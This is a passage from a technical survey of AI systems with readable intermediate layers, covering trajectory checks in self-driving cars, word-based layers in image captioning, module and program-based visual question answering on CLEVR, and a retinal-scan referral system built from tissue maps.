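Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks it if it breaks a rule or risks a collision. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that software can compare a trajectory with the drivable area, the route and the positions of obstacles, whereas a raw steering command is hard to interpret or constrain. Müller's 2018 waypoints could be checked in the same way. Such a check can stop a bad plan even when nobody understands how the network produced it, but it could miss a pedestrian who is missing from the structured outputs.

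Developers disagree about how much of this structure a self-driving car needs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour Waymo, which already has a head start.

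According to the trade publication Teslarati, Tesla built a method that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds to make its end-to-end network easier to interpret and test.

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains driving in words. It generates descriptions from a driving model's intermediate perception, prediction and planning outputs, so the text reflects what the model computed and not just what the camera recorded. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) takes a planner with no named layer and trains a sparse autoencoder on it, a second network that breaks the planner's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Changing individual features altered the planned path in predictable ways. Researchers can therefore intervene on a network that wasn't designed for it, but they have to work out what each feature represents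 after training.

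## Word and attribute layers in image captioning and question answering

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence. A caption may need any of thousands of words, whereas a driving controller can work from a dozen measurements, so the groups that built named layers for captioning filled them with words. A simpler competing design had no named layer.

### The standard captioning design of 2015

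Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, borrowed this design from machine translation, where one network turned a sentence into a list of numbers and another turned the list into a sentence in a different language. They kept the network that writes and put a convolutional network, pretrained to classify images, in place of the other. The writing network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that keeps a running list of numbers and updates it after each word. For an image I and a caption S, it computes

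p(S | I) = ∏ₜ p(Sₜ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁),

where Sₜ is the caption's word number t. Training raises this probability for captions that people wrote. The image features enter the LSTM once, before the first word. When Vinyals and colleagues supplied them at every word, the results got worse because the network could fit noise in the image.

Researchers mostly score captions automatically, by comparing them with captions people wrote for the same picture. BLEU-1 is the share of a caption's words that also occur in the human captions, and BLEU-4 combines the shares for sequences of one to four words. CIDEr also counts shared sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. BLEU and CIDEr scores are multiplied by 100 here, and CIDEr can exceed 100. Most experiments use COCO, a public set of everyday photographs with five human captions each.

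### A layer of 256 words

Older captioning systems detected objects and properties first, then fitted them into sentence templates. The new design skipped the detection step. In *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015) restored the step and compared the results to find out whether skipping it had helped or hurt.

Wu and colleagues use as concepts the 256 most common words in the training captions, after merging forms such as "ride" and "riding" or "bag" and "bags" and dropping function words such as "of". The list mixes objects, actions and properties, and they call them all attributes. Rohrbach also counts objects as attributes. Each photograph is labeled with the listed words that appear in its captions, so no one had to label anything by hand. A photograph whose captions don't mention a tree is therefore labeled as having none,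 even if one is visible.

A VGG network pretrained on ImageNet learns to score all 256 words at once. As in PANDA, the training error has a separate term for each word, so "dog" and "boat" can both score high for the same image.

A small object may barely affect the network's scores for a whole picture. For a new photograph, a separate program therefore proposes hundreds of windows, sorts them into 10 groups by overlap and keeps the best 5 from each. The network scores these 50 windows and the whole picture, and the method takes the highest score for each word as that word's value. If "phone" gets a probability of 0.2 for the whole picture and 0.9 for the best window, its value is 0.9.

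The resulting 256 probabilities replace the image features. The LSTM receives them before it generates the first word and gets nothing else from the image, so the word layer is a full bottleneck. The LSTM can still write any of 8,791 words. For one photograph, the top five words were "field", "two", "tree", "grass" and "giraffe", and one of the captions was "Two giraffes are standing in a grassy field."

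The layer doesn't record where things are or which words belong together. A red car beside a blue bus and a blue car beside a red bus could produce the same 256 numbers.

### What the word layer added

The table shows captioning scores on COCO. The whole-picture row comes from *Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2016), the extended version of the study.

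| What the LSTM receives | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, network trained on ImageNet only | 19 | 56 |
| Image features, network fine-tuned on the 256 words | 25 | 73 |
| Word probabilities from the whole picture | 30 | 83 |
| Word probabilities from regions | 31 | 94 |
| True words | 40 | 107 |

CIDEr rose by 10 points when the LSTM received whole-picture word probabilities instead of the fine-tuned features. The network computes the probabilities from those features, so they can't contain more information about the picture than the features do. Wu and colleagues suggest that a separately trained word layer discards irrelevant image details, which the LSTM would otherwise try to connect with variations in wording. Scoring individual image regions for words added another 11 points.

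The comparison with the ImageNet features overstates the benefit of the word layer, because Wu's versions without it were weak. Vinyals and colleagues had already reached a CIDEr of 86 with a newer image network and no such layer. On COCO's official test, whose human captions are not public, Wu's system with the word layer scored 92 and Vinyals's system scored 94.

Human judges also preferred the word system, rating 25% of its captions as good as a human caption or better, compared with 15% for the direct version with ImageNet features. The word system did much better on the automatic measures, outscoring human captions on 13 of the 14 in the official test.

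The scores with true words suggest that better word detection would help, but they overstate the benefit. The true words come from the human captions used to score the system, so they give the LSTM information about what people chose to mention as well as what is in the picture.

Wu and colleagues used the same layer for visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about a picture. The LSTM receives the 256 probabilities and the words of the question, then produces the answer. The COCO-QA dataset has one-word answers. The VQA dataset has open-ended questions, and an answer gets full marks if at least three of ten people gave it.

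| Information about the image | COCO-QA accuracy (%) | VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features, network trained on ImageNet only | 50.73 | 54.06 |
| Features, network fine-tuned on the 256 words | 58.34 | 55.34 |
| Word probabilities from regions | 61.38 | 55.84 |
| True words | 67.66 | not reported |

The VQA score for ImageNet features comes from a similar system by the dataset's creators. On VQA, the word layer scored only half a point higher than the fine-tuned features. A system that received only the question scored 48.89%, and people scored 83.30%. A program made the COCO-QA questions from the captions, so the true words often include the answer.

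The gains depended on the type of question. On the VQA validation set, accuracy on questions beginning "what animal" rose from 27.77% with ImageNet features to 61.39% with the word layer, and accuracy on "what sport" questions rose from 65.65% to 91.02%. Accuracy on "is there" questions hardly changed, going from 86.66% to 87.10%. Accuracy on "how many" questions rose only from 34.42% to 39.14%, which is unsurprising because the layer merges singular and plural forms such as "bag" and "bags".

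### Looking up the words

Unlike unnamed features, words can serve as search terms in other sources of knowledge. Wu and colleagues first extended the layer to 9,762 words with WordNet, a database of relations between words. Each new word j gets the value

maxᵢ vᵢSᵢⱼ,

where vᵢ is the probability of original word i and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two words, computed from how people use them in text. If "bed" has a probability of 0.9 and its similarity to "hammock" is 0.6, "hammock" gets at least 0.54. This raised VQA accuracy from 55.84% to 57.62%.

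The extended version also looked up the top five words in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and gave the LSTM a summary of the retrieved text. Accuracy on "why" questions rose from 7.77% to 11.88%. The biggest improvement came from generating captions and passing the caption network's internal state to the answering network, which raised COCO-QA accuracy from 61.38% to 69.02%.

The captions couldn't have added any information about the image, because the caption network received only the same 256 probabilities. But the network had learned from human captions how the words combine. COCO-QA's questions come from captions, which favours this approach, but accuracy on the VQA validation set also rose, from 51.60% to 55.04%.

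### Three other ways to use detected words

A group at Microsoft Research had built a word layer before Wu's. Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, used the 1,000 most common caption words, which cover over 92% of the text in the training captions. Their network scores each word in overlapping windows and combines the window probabilities pⱼ as

1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pⱼ).

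Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78. A statistical language model then generates candidate sentences, choosing each word based on the preceding words and the detected words it hasn't used yet.

The design is a bottleneck up to the final step, which ranks the candidate sentences partly by how well each matches the whole image in a shared vector space. This matching score provides a narrow way around the bottleneck, since it can affect which sentence is chosen but can't produce a new one. Adding it raised BLEU from 23.6 to 25.7.

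Fang and colleagues also measured the layer's average precision in detecting words. It was 34.0 over all 1,000 words, compared with 2.9 for guessing. It was 41.4 for nouns and 20.7 for verbs, and scores for individual words ranged from 94.6 for "polar" to 1.0 for "before". These figures probably understate the detectors' accuracy, because a correct detection counts as an error if no caption mentions the word.

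You, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Image Captioning with Semantic Attention*, gave the LSTM the image features once, at the start, and then let it draw on the ten highest-scoring words throughout the sentence. At each step, detected word i gets a weight

αᵢ ∝ exp(eₜ₋₁ᵀ U eᵢ),

where eₜ₋₁ is the word vector of the word just written, eᵢ that of the detected word, and U a grid of learned weights. The weights add up to 1. The LSTM's next input combines the previous word with the weighted sum of the detected words, and a similar set of weights influences which word it writes. In a caption about ducks, the weight on "swimming" peaked just after the LSTM had written "ducks".

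This design has a side channel, but the words clearly affect the caption. For one photograph, the detected word "clock" led the model to describe a clock tower in the background instead of the main objects. BLEU-4 also rose with the quality of the words, from 28.1 with words copied from the captions of similar photographs to 30.4 with a trained detector and 53.4 with ground-truth words.

*Boosting Image Captioning with Attributes* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2016) provides the best comparison of ways to feed word probabilities and image features into an LSTM, because it uses the same LSTM design, 1,000 word probabilities and image features throughout.

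| What the LSTM receives | Wiring | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Image features once | No named layer | 84.3 |
| Word probabilities once | Bottleneck | 96.0 |
| Word probabilities once, then image features once | Side channel | 98.4 |
| Word probabilities once, image features at every word | Side channel | 90.6 |
| Image features once, word probabilities at every word | Side channel | 98.6 |

The words alone scored 11.7 points higher than the image features. Some of this lead probably comes from training, since the word detectors learned from COCO captions and scored image regions, while the features came from a network trained on ImageNet. Adding the features to the words raised the score by at most 2.6 points, so the bottleneck lost little useful information. Supplying the features at every word of the caption lowered the score below that of the words alone, which agrees with an earlier result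 of Vinyals and colleagues. Wu and colleagues had also found that adding image features to their word layer lowered BLEU-1, from 74 to 71. The effect of adding image features therefore depends on how and when they enter the network.

The side channel makes it harder to trace where the words in a caption came from. For a photograph of a man leading sheep along a road, the eight top words included "herd" and "cows" but not "sheep", yet the caption mentioned a sheep. That word could have come from the image features or from further down the list.

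The next table shows scores on COCO's official test.

| System | Path around the words | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues | No word layer | 94.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | None | 92 |
| Fang and colleagues | Image match when ranking sentences | 91.2 |
| You and colleagues | Image features before the first word | 94.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | Image features after the word probabilities | 98.4 |

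The systems used different image networks, and Yao's was the newest, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring. It does show that systems could score competitively with or without a word layer. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report in a second paper called *Show and Tell* that their direct system tied for first place with a Microsoft Research team in COCO's 2015 captioning contest.

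### From words to region features

In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) still trained on named concepts but no longer passed the names to the captioning and question-answering models. They trained an object detector on Visual Genome, a set of photographs with labelled objects and attributes. The detector learned to predict 1,600 object classes, with an extra output for 400 attribute classes to help the network learn good features.

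The detector selects up to 100 regions per picture and represents each with 2,048 numbers. The captioning or question-answering network weights each region according to the question or the words written so far, and uses the weighted average in its next step. The detector can also label each region, for example with a colour and an object, but the second network does not receive these labels. Predicting attributes is therefore an auxiliary task, as in the face and pedestrian networks.

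Replacing features from a uniform grid with region features raised CIDEr from 105.4 to 113.5 with ordinary training, and from 111.1 to 120.1 when Anderson and colleagues trained the network to maximise CIDEr itself. Accuracy on the second version of VQA rose from 59.4% to 63.2%, and on questions with numerical answers from 37.7% to 42.8%. The system won the 2017 VQA Challenge. The two kinds of features differed in both their regions and their training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attribute labels contributed.

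On the official captioning test, Anderson's system narrowly beat word layers, scoring 117.9 against 116 for a later version of Yao's system. But region features were easy to adopt, because other groups could download them and swap them in for their existing image features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) lists Anderson's system with eight others that direct attention to objects instead of grid cells.

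Region features also overcame some limits of the word list. They keep each object's colour, shape and surroundings together, so a red car and a blue bus stay distinct, and they can hold details that the vocabulary has no word for.

In exchange, people lost the ability to read or correct what the language model received. They can still see which regions got high weights. For the question "What room are they in?", the network gave most weight to the stovetop and answered "kitchen". But the weight doesn't show what information the network took from that region. If the detector labels a sheep "white dog", changing the label has no effect on the caption. A user can delete the whole region, but can't change "dog" to "sheep" and keep "white".

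### Joint image-text models

The next step was to learn image features directly from pictures paired with text. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) uses training targets much like Wu's, a list of zeros and ones marking which objects, attributes and actions a caption mentions. The model is trained to predict these words only so that it learns good image features. CLIP (2021) matches pictures to whole captions and has no fixed word list.

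Some later models again took words as an extra input. *Efficient Vision-Language Pretraining with Visual Concepts and Hierarchical Alignment* (2022) gives a model both a picture and a list of related phrases. For a photograph of a cow and a man in the water, the list included "holstein cow" but also "bear swimming" and "collie dog". Because the model also receives the picture, it may ignore such mistakes in the list, but also a user's corrections to it.

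Other designs of the period used whole sentences or the steps of a program as the readable bottleneck instead of a word list. In 2026, most people who want a picture described or a question about it answered use a general chat model, which receives the image as vectors whose components have no names. They can ask the model to list the objects before answering, but it can still use those vectors directly when it answers.

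## Visual question answering by inspectable programs

A list of detected words doesn't record which object in a picture is red or what stands beside it. Around 2015, researchers began building systems that answer questions about such details in steps, each producing an output a person can inspect. For example, "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes a short program: find the red shapes, find the circles, move to the places above the circles, and check whether a red shape is there.

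### Neural module networks

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues gave each kind of step its own small network, called a module. A standard grammar parser reduces the question to an expression, so "what color is the truck" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules turn the expression into a layout, which specifies the modules to use and how to connect them. Most modules output an attention map, whose values should be high where the image contains what the module is named for.

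The system has five kinds of module:

- attend[red] marks the red areas of the image;
- re-attend[above] takes a map and moves its high values upwards;
- combine[and] merges two maps;
- classify[color] takes a map and the image, and names a colour;
- measure[is] takes only a map and answers yes or no.

Later systems call similar modules "find", "relate" or "count".

The example image is a 3 × 3 grid with a red triangle at the top centre, a blue circle in the middle and a red square at the bottom left. The program for the question about a red shape above a circle runs as follows, with invented values.

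| Step | Module | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attend[red] | Top centre 0.9, bottom left 0.9 |
| 2 | attend[circle] | Middle 0.8 |
| 3 | re-attend[above], applied to step 2 | Top centre 0.8 |
| 4 | combine[and], applied to steps 1 and 3 | Top centre 0.8 |
| 5 | measure[is], applied to step 4 | "Yes" |

In step 4, each square gets the smaller of its two values, so the red square at the bottom left drops out. If step 2 had missed the circle, its map and the next two would be almost empty, and the answer would be "no". A person could mark the circle on the map by hand and rerun the later steps to get "yes".

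Training uses only pictures, questions and answers, with no labels for the maps. Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience" because attend[red] isn't set up in advance to detect red things. They relied on reuse to teach it to do so, since the same module appears in many questions about red things and detecting red helps answer all of them.

The module network got 90.6% right on SHAPES, a set of simple synthetic pictures with 244 different yes/no questions. A network without modules got 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer got 63.0%. When the researchers left the longest questions out of training, the module network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

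On photographs, the modules contributed much less. The full system scored 55.1% on the VQA dataset, but it averaged the module network's answer with that of an LSTM that received only the question and could guess, for example, that a bear is brown. On the development part of the test, the combination scored 54.8% and the modules alone 42.7%, less than a question-only LSTM. This was partly because the parser discarded details such as the difference between "what is flying" and "what are flying", and reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely).

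### CLEVR

Questions about photographs are a poor test of multi-step reasoning, since most need only one or two facts and many have a predictable answer. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) therefore generated the *CLEVR* dataset by computer. It has 100,000 rendered pictures and almost a million questions. Each picture contains three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders that come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. One question asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is itself to the left of a big sphere.

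The questions come from 90 templates, and each question has a program that computes the answer from the true list of objects. Researchers can therefore check a system's intermediate steps as well as its answers. The generator also balances the answers within each template, so a network that receives only the question gets about 50% right on questions about size, which has two possible values, and about 12.5% on questions about colour, which has eight.

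People answered 92.6% of the CLEVR questions correctly, and the best of the early networks answered about 68.5%. Johnson and colleagues warned that high accuracy on CLEVR shouldn't be a goal in itself, because a hand-crafted system with built-in knowledge of its small world might do well on it and fail on real pictures.

### Learning the layout

The parser that Andreas's group used couldn't handle CLEVR's long questions. The group's follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), introduced a model that learned to choose a layout, but only from a few candidates built from a parser's output. In 2017, two groups replaced the parser with a network that generates the layout from the question one module at a time, much as a translation network generates a sentence.

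Choosing a module is a discrete decision, so ordinary training can't adjust it in small steps. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, first trained the network to imitate layouts derived from CLEVR's programs, then used reinforcement learning to reward layouts that led to good answers. Reinforcement learning alone reached 69.0% on CLEVR, imitation alone 78.9% and both together 83.7%. On photographs from VQA, the system scored 64.9%. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 64.7% with the same image features and no modules.

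Hu's modules still passed on maps that a person could view, but one map showed a possible problem, because the module that produced it was doing more than its name implied. The module was supposed to find a red metal object, but it also used the word "right" from elsewhere in the question and concentrated on the left half of the picture. That was a sensible place to search, since the next step would look to the right of the object.

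In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) got much higher accuracy by giving up the readable maps. All their modules share one general design and pass on whole stacks of unnamed feature maps, so a user can read the program but not the results of its steps. The system reached 96.9% accuracy with all of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 88.6% with 9,000.

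### Maps designed to be read

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, recovered the maps without losing accuracy. Each module that locates something outputs a single map with values between 0 and 1. The next module multiplies the image features by this map, so it receives nothing from areas where the map is zero. At each point, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger, without any learning.

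To measure readability, the group checked how often the centre of a highlighted region fell on an object that the step should have selected. In their first version, precision was 0.41 and recall 0.86, although the system answered 98.7% of questions correctly. Most of the errors were faint values on the empty background, which later modules ignored. A training penalty on large map values raised precision to 0.90, and refining the grid from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 points raised it to 0.98, with recall at 0.99. Accuracy was 98.5% with the penalty alone and 99.1% with both changes, so the finer grid probably produced the gain in accuracy. The researchers found both faults by looking at the maps.

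The maps also helped explain a failure. In a variant of CLEVR called CoGenT, the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and the training cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. When the test pictures swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. In one picture, the "cube" map left out a cyan cube and partly covered a brown cylinder. The system identified 90% of shapes correctly in the familiar combinations and 22% in the new ones, so its "cube" module had learned something closer to "cube in one of four colours".

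Mascharka's system isn't readable all the way through. The modules that determine a colour or compare two objects still output unnamed features.

### Answering from a table

In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) removed the neural modules. One network, the scene parser, turns the picture into a table with a row for each object. Another, the question parser, turns the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table.

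Suppose the question is "How many cubes are the same colour as the large sphere?" and the scene parser produces this table:

| Object | Shape | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere | Large | Blue | Rubber |
| 2 | Cube | Small | Blue | Metal |
| 3 | Cube | Large | Purple | Metal |
| 4 | Cylinder | Small | Red | Rubber |

The program selects the large objects (1 and 3), keeps the sphere (1), finds the other objects of the same colour (2), keeps the cubes (2) and counts them. The answer is 1. If someone sees that object 3 is really blue and corrects its colour, the fourth step returns objects 2 and 3 and the answer becomes 2. The table is a full bottleneck, because the Python code receives nothing else from the picture.

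Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 generated pictures with every object's outline and attributes labelled. They trained the question parser on a few annotated programs, then on question-answer pairs using reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer. Accuracy was 74.4% with 90 annotated programs, 89.5% with 180 and 99.8% with 270. The table takes up less than 100 bytes per picture, while Johnson's system has to store an image or feature maps of at least 20,000 bytes.

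With 9,000 annotated programs, the question parser almost always recovered the correct program, while Johnson's generator did so only about half the time and tended to produce long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. A readable program can therefore misrepresent the question even when the answer is correct.

Yi's system scored only 63.9% on the swapped colours of CoGenT because its scene parser had learned to infer shape from colour. The system's parts were separate, so the group could easily fix this by training a shape recogniser on grey pictures, without changing the question parser or the Python code. Accuracy rose to 98.4%.

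The system did worse on CLEVR-Humans, which pairs the same kind of picture with questions that people wrote, scoring at most 67.8%. Perfect arithmetic on the table therefore doesn't help much when the question parser fails. Johnson's system scored 49.2% with 500 annotated programs, but the two systems were nearly level at 18,000 programs.

### Learning the concepts from answers

Yi's method needs a label for every object's shape, colour, size and material. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, replaced these labels with questions and answers. A detector, pretrained on pictures with boxes around the objects, finds each object and a network computes features for it. For each attribute, such as shape, another operation turns the features into a vector. Each concept, such as "cube", has a learned vector of its own. The probability that an object is a cube is

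σ((s − γ)/τ),

where s is the similarity between the object's shape vector and the "cube" vector, γ and τ are constants, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0 gives 0.12.

The program runs on these probabilities instead of definite table entries. It represents "red cubes", for instance, as a list with one probability per object, so training can backpropagate an error in the answer through the program and adjust the vector for "red". Training begins with short questions about scenes with up to three objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?", and moves on to relations and longer questions. Mao and colleagues found this order essential.

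The system reached 98.9% on CLEVR with no annotated programs, and it classified objects' attributes with about 99% accuracy. With a tenth of the training pictures, it still scored 98.9%, while Mascharka's network fell to 54.2%. On a set of real photographs, its accuracy was only comparable to that of networks without programs.

### Matching accuracy without modules

Three networks from the same years give strong reason to doubt that answering in named steps is what makes a system accurate on CLEVR.

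*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) uses one small network to compare every pair of places in the image, then sums the results. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) uses the question to adjust an ordinary image network. For each feature map F, a second network computes two numbers, γ and β, from the question, and the image network replaces F with γF + β. This lets the question amplify some maps and switch others off. The MAC network, from *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), repeats the same general-purpose step several times, whatever the question.

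| System | What passes between steps | Annotated programs | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Attention maps | About 700,000 | 83.7 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Unnamed feature maps | About 700,000 | 96.9 |
| Mascharka and colleagues | Attention maps, then unnamed features | About 700,000 | 99.1 |
| Yi and colleagues | Table of objects, then results computed from it | 270 | 99.8 |
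| Mao and colleagues | Probabilities for each object | 0 | 98.9 |
| Santoro and colleagues | No named steps | 0 | 95.5 |
| Perez and colleagues | No named steps | 0 | 97.7 |
| MAC network | No named steps | 0 | 98.9 |

A network can therefore answer these questions without named steps or program labels. The steps offered a clearer advantage when training data was scarce. Trained on a tenth of the images, the MAC network scored 67.3%, while Mao's model scored 98.9%.

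### Do modules do what their names say?

The other reason for using modules is that people can follow them, but only if each module does the job it is named for. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules do this on NLVR2, a dataset in which a system must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both sets and checks that the counts are equal.

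In this system, a detector proposes boxes around objects, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. Annotators drew the boxes that each module should select for 536 examples. A box is selected if its probability is above 0.5, and a selected box is correct if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5. If a picture has four dogs and "find" selects three boxes, two of them on different dogs, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and the F1 score is 0.57. The researchers gave the system correct programs, so errors in parsing the sentence couldn't lower the scores.

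The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules' F1 score averaged only 0.11, compared with a best possible score of 0.89 given the detector's boxes. In one case the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the "count" module still output the correct number, three.

This was possible because "count" received the boxes' image features as well as their probabilities, so it could find and count the objects itself. Correcting the output of "find" by hand might even worsen such a network's answer, since "count" never learned to use correct probabilities.

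Subramanian and colleagues tried three remedies, including a simpler counter that doesn't receive the image features. The simplest version adds up the boxes' probabilities, but it would count 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Another version learns to ignore unlikely and overlapping boxes. The researchers also pretrained "find" and "filter" on another dataset with labelled boxes.

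The third was to blank out every word that a module isn't meant to use. The underlying network mixes information between the words of a sentence, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may also encode "red". "Find" may then select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. Without this change, "find" missed all the llamas in one picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of them was eating.

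| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7 | not applicable |
| Counter with image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counter that ignores overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, with pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, with pretraining and hidden words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The best version lost 2.5 points of accuracy and still scored far below 0.89. Its modules did better on common objects, averaging 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. Part of the shortfall is due to the measure, because people find it hard to draw a box around grass or water.

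More faithful modules didn't help the system with longer programs or new combinations of steps, and the least faithful version tended to do best on these. But on questions about written passages, labels for the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when training covered "maximum" and "greater than" and the test covered "minimum" and "less than".

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), a theoretical analysis of simplified networks, is consistent with the remedies that hide inputs from modules. It finds that a module fails to specialise if it receives any information beyond its own sub-task. Yi's Python steps avoid the problem because they are not learned, so the "count" step always counts. Errors in that design come from the table or the program, and a person can check both.

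### Programs written by language models

Yi's approach depends on a table with the right columns, but four attributes and a position are not enough to describe a photograph. Language models made it possible to keep the program without the fixed table. According to the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), VisProg (2023) used GPT-3 to write short programs that call existing vision models, without task-specific training. ViperGPT, from the same year, used the code-writing model Codex to write Python code that does the counting, sorting and branching itself.

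*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) lists five kinds of step in VisProg's programs for question answering. To answer "Is there a dog to the left of the car?", a program could use LOC to locate the car, CROP to cut out the area to its left, VQA to ask a question-answering network about dogs in that area, EVAL to turn the reply into "yes" or "no", and RESULT to return it.

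A user can read this program and look at the crop, but can't follow the reasoning inside the question-answering network. Nothing limits how much of the work that network does, and a program that sends it the whole picture and question would be readable but useless as an explanation. The 2025 paper makes VisProg's programs trainable from final answers. In Subramanian's tests, training on final answers alone didn't ensure that modules did what their names describe, so the intermediate outputs of systems trained this way need checking too.

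Programs also don't guarantee better answers. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several of the previous best results on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, came from methods that didn't use such tools.

Recent systems use programs for narrower purposes. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) starts from a few pictures that follow a hidden rule and a few that don't. A vision-language model names the relevant objects, properties and actions. The system then searches for the program that best separates the two groups and outputs it as a readable rule.

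In *VisualCoding* (2026), a model writes Python programs from basic operations on shapes, colours and regions, and revises them based on their performance on training examples. The system then freezes each program and attaches a rule for which inputs it suits. It returns the program's answer to a new question only if the input satisfies that rule. People can inspect such a program once and reuse it, whereas VisProg writes a new one for every question.

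*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) returns to something close to Yi's table. In one experiment, a model receives a picture and a structured description of it, then writes a question, an answer and a program that computes the answer from the description. The program is run to check the answer. This catches faulty reasoning, but a wrong answer can pass if the description contains an error, such as listing a blue cube as purple.

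## Diagnosing eye disease from a tissue map

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for hospital patients with a readable intermediate layer, built by researchers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network labels every point of an eye scan with a type of tissue, and a second uses only those labels to recommend how soon a specialist should see the patient. Koh and colleagues describe the system as a bottleneck built for one particular task.

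### The scan and the two networks

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces a three-dimensional picture of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It works like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It shows details as small as about 5 micrometres. The scans in this study have 128 slices and cover a block 6 mm wide, 6 mm long and 2.3 mm deep around the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision.

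Moorfields sorts patients into four groups. Patients with abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina get an urgent referral, and those with swelling from leaked fluid, as in diabetes, get a semi-urgent one. Patients with other diseases get a routine referral, and the rest need only observation.

The first network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse summary and expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that carry the fine detail across. It gives each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) one of 15 labels. The labels cover normal structures, signs of disease such as fluid inside or under the retina, and three kinds of fault in the scan, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists labelled three to five slices by hand in each of 877 scans, about as much work as labelling 21 scans completely. Spreading the work across many scans let them cover many patients and diseases,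 and the trained network labels the remaining slices.

The second network receives the tissue map at reduced resolution and outputs probabilities for the four referral decisions and for ten findings, such as a macular hole. It was trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, with labels from hospital records and specialists' review. Nobody marked tissues in these scans. The first network produced the maps, so the second learned from the kind of imperfect map it would receive in use, as Müller's driving network did. Koh and colleagues later called this order of training "sequential". Referral errors never change the first network, so it learns the label "fluid" only from what the ophthalmologists marked as fluid.

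### Five maps of one scan

Many scans have ambiguous regions that two specialists could reasonably label differently. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the first network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The five maps agree where the scan is clear and tend to differ where it is ambiguous. Five copies of the second network then process each map, and the system averages the 25 results.

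Suppose the layer of cells beneath the retina has lifted in one place. Three maps label the space under it as fibrous tissue with blood vessels, which suggests an urgent case, and two label it as clear fluid. If, to use invented numbers, the first three maps lead to an average probability of 0.9 for "urgent" and the other two to 0.2, the overall probability is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 0.62. An ordinary classifier could also output 0.62, but it would not provide maps that a doctor could compare to find the spot that caused the doubt.

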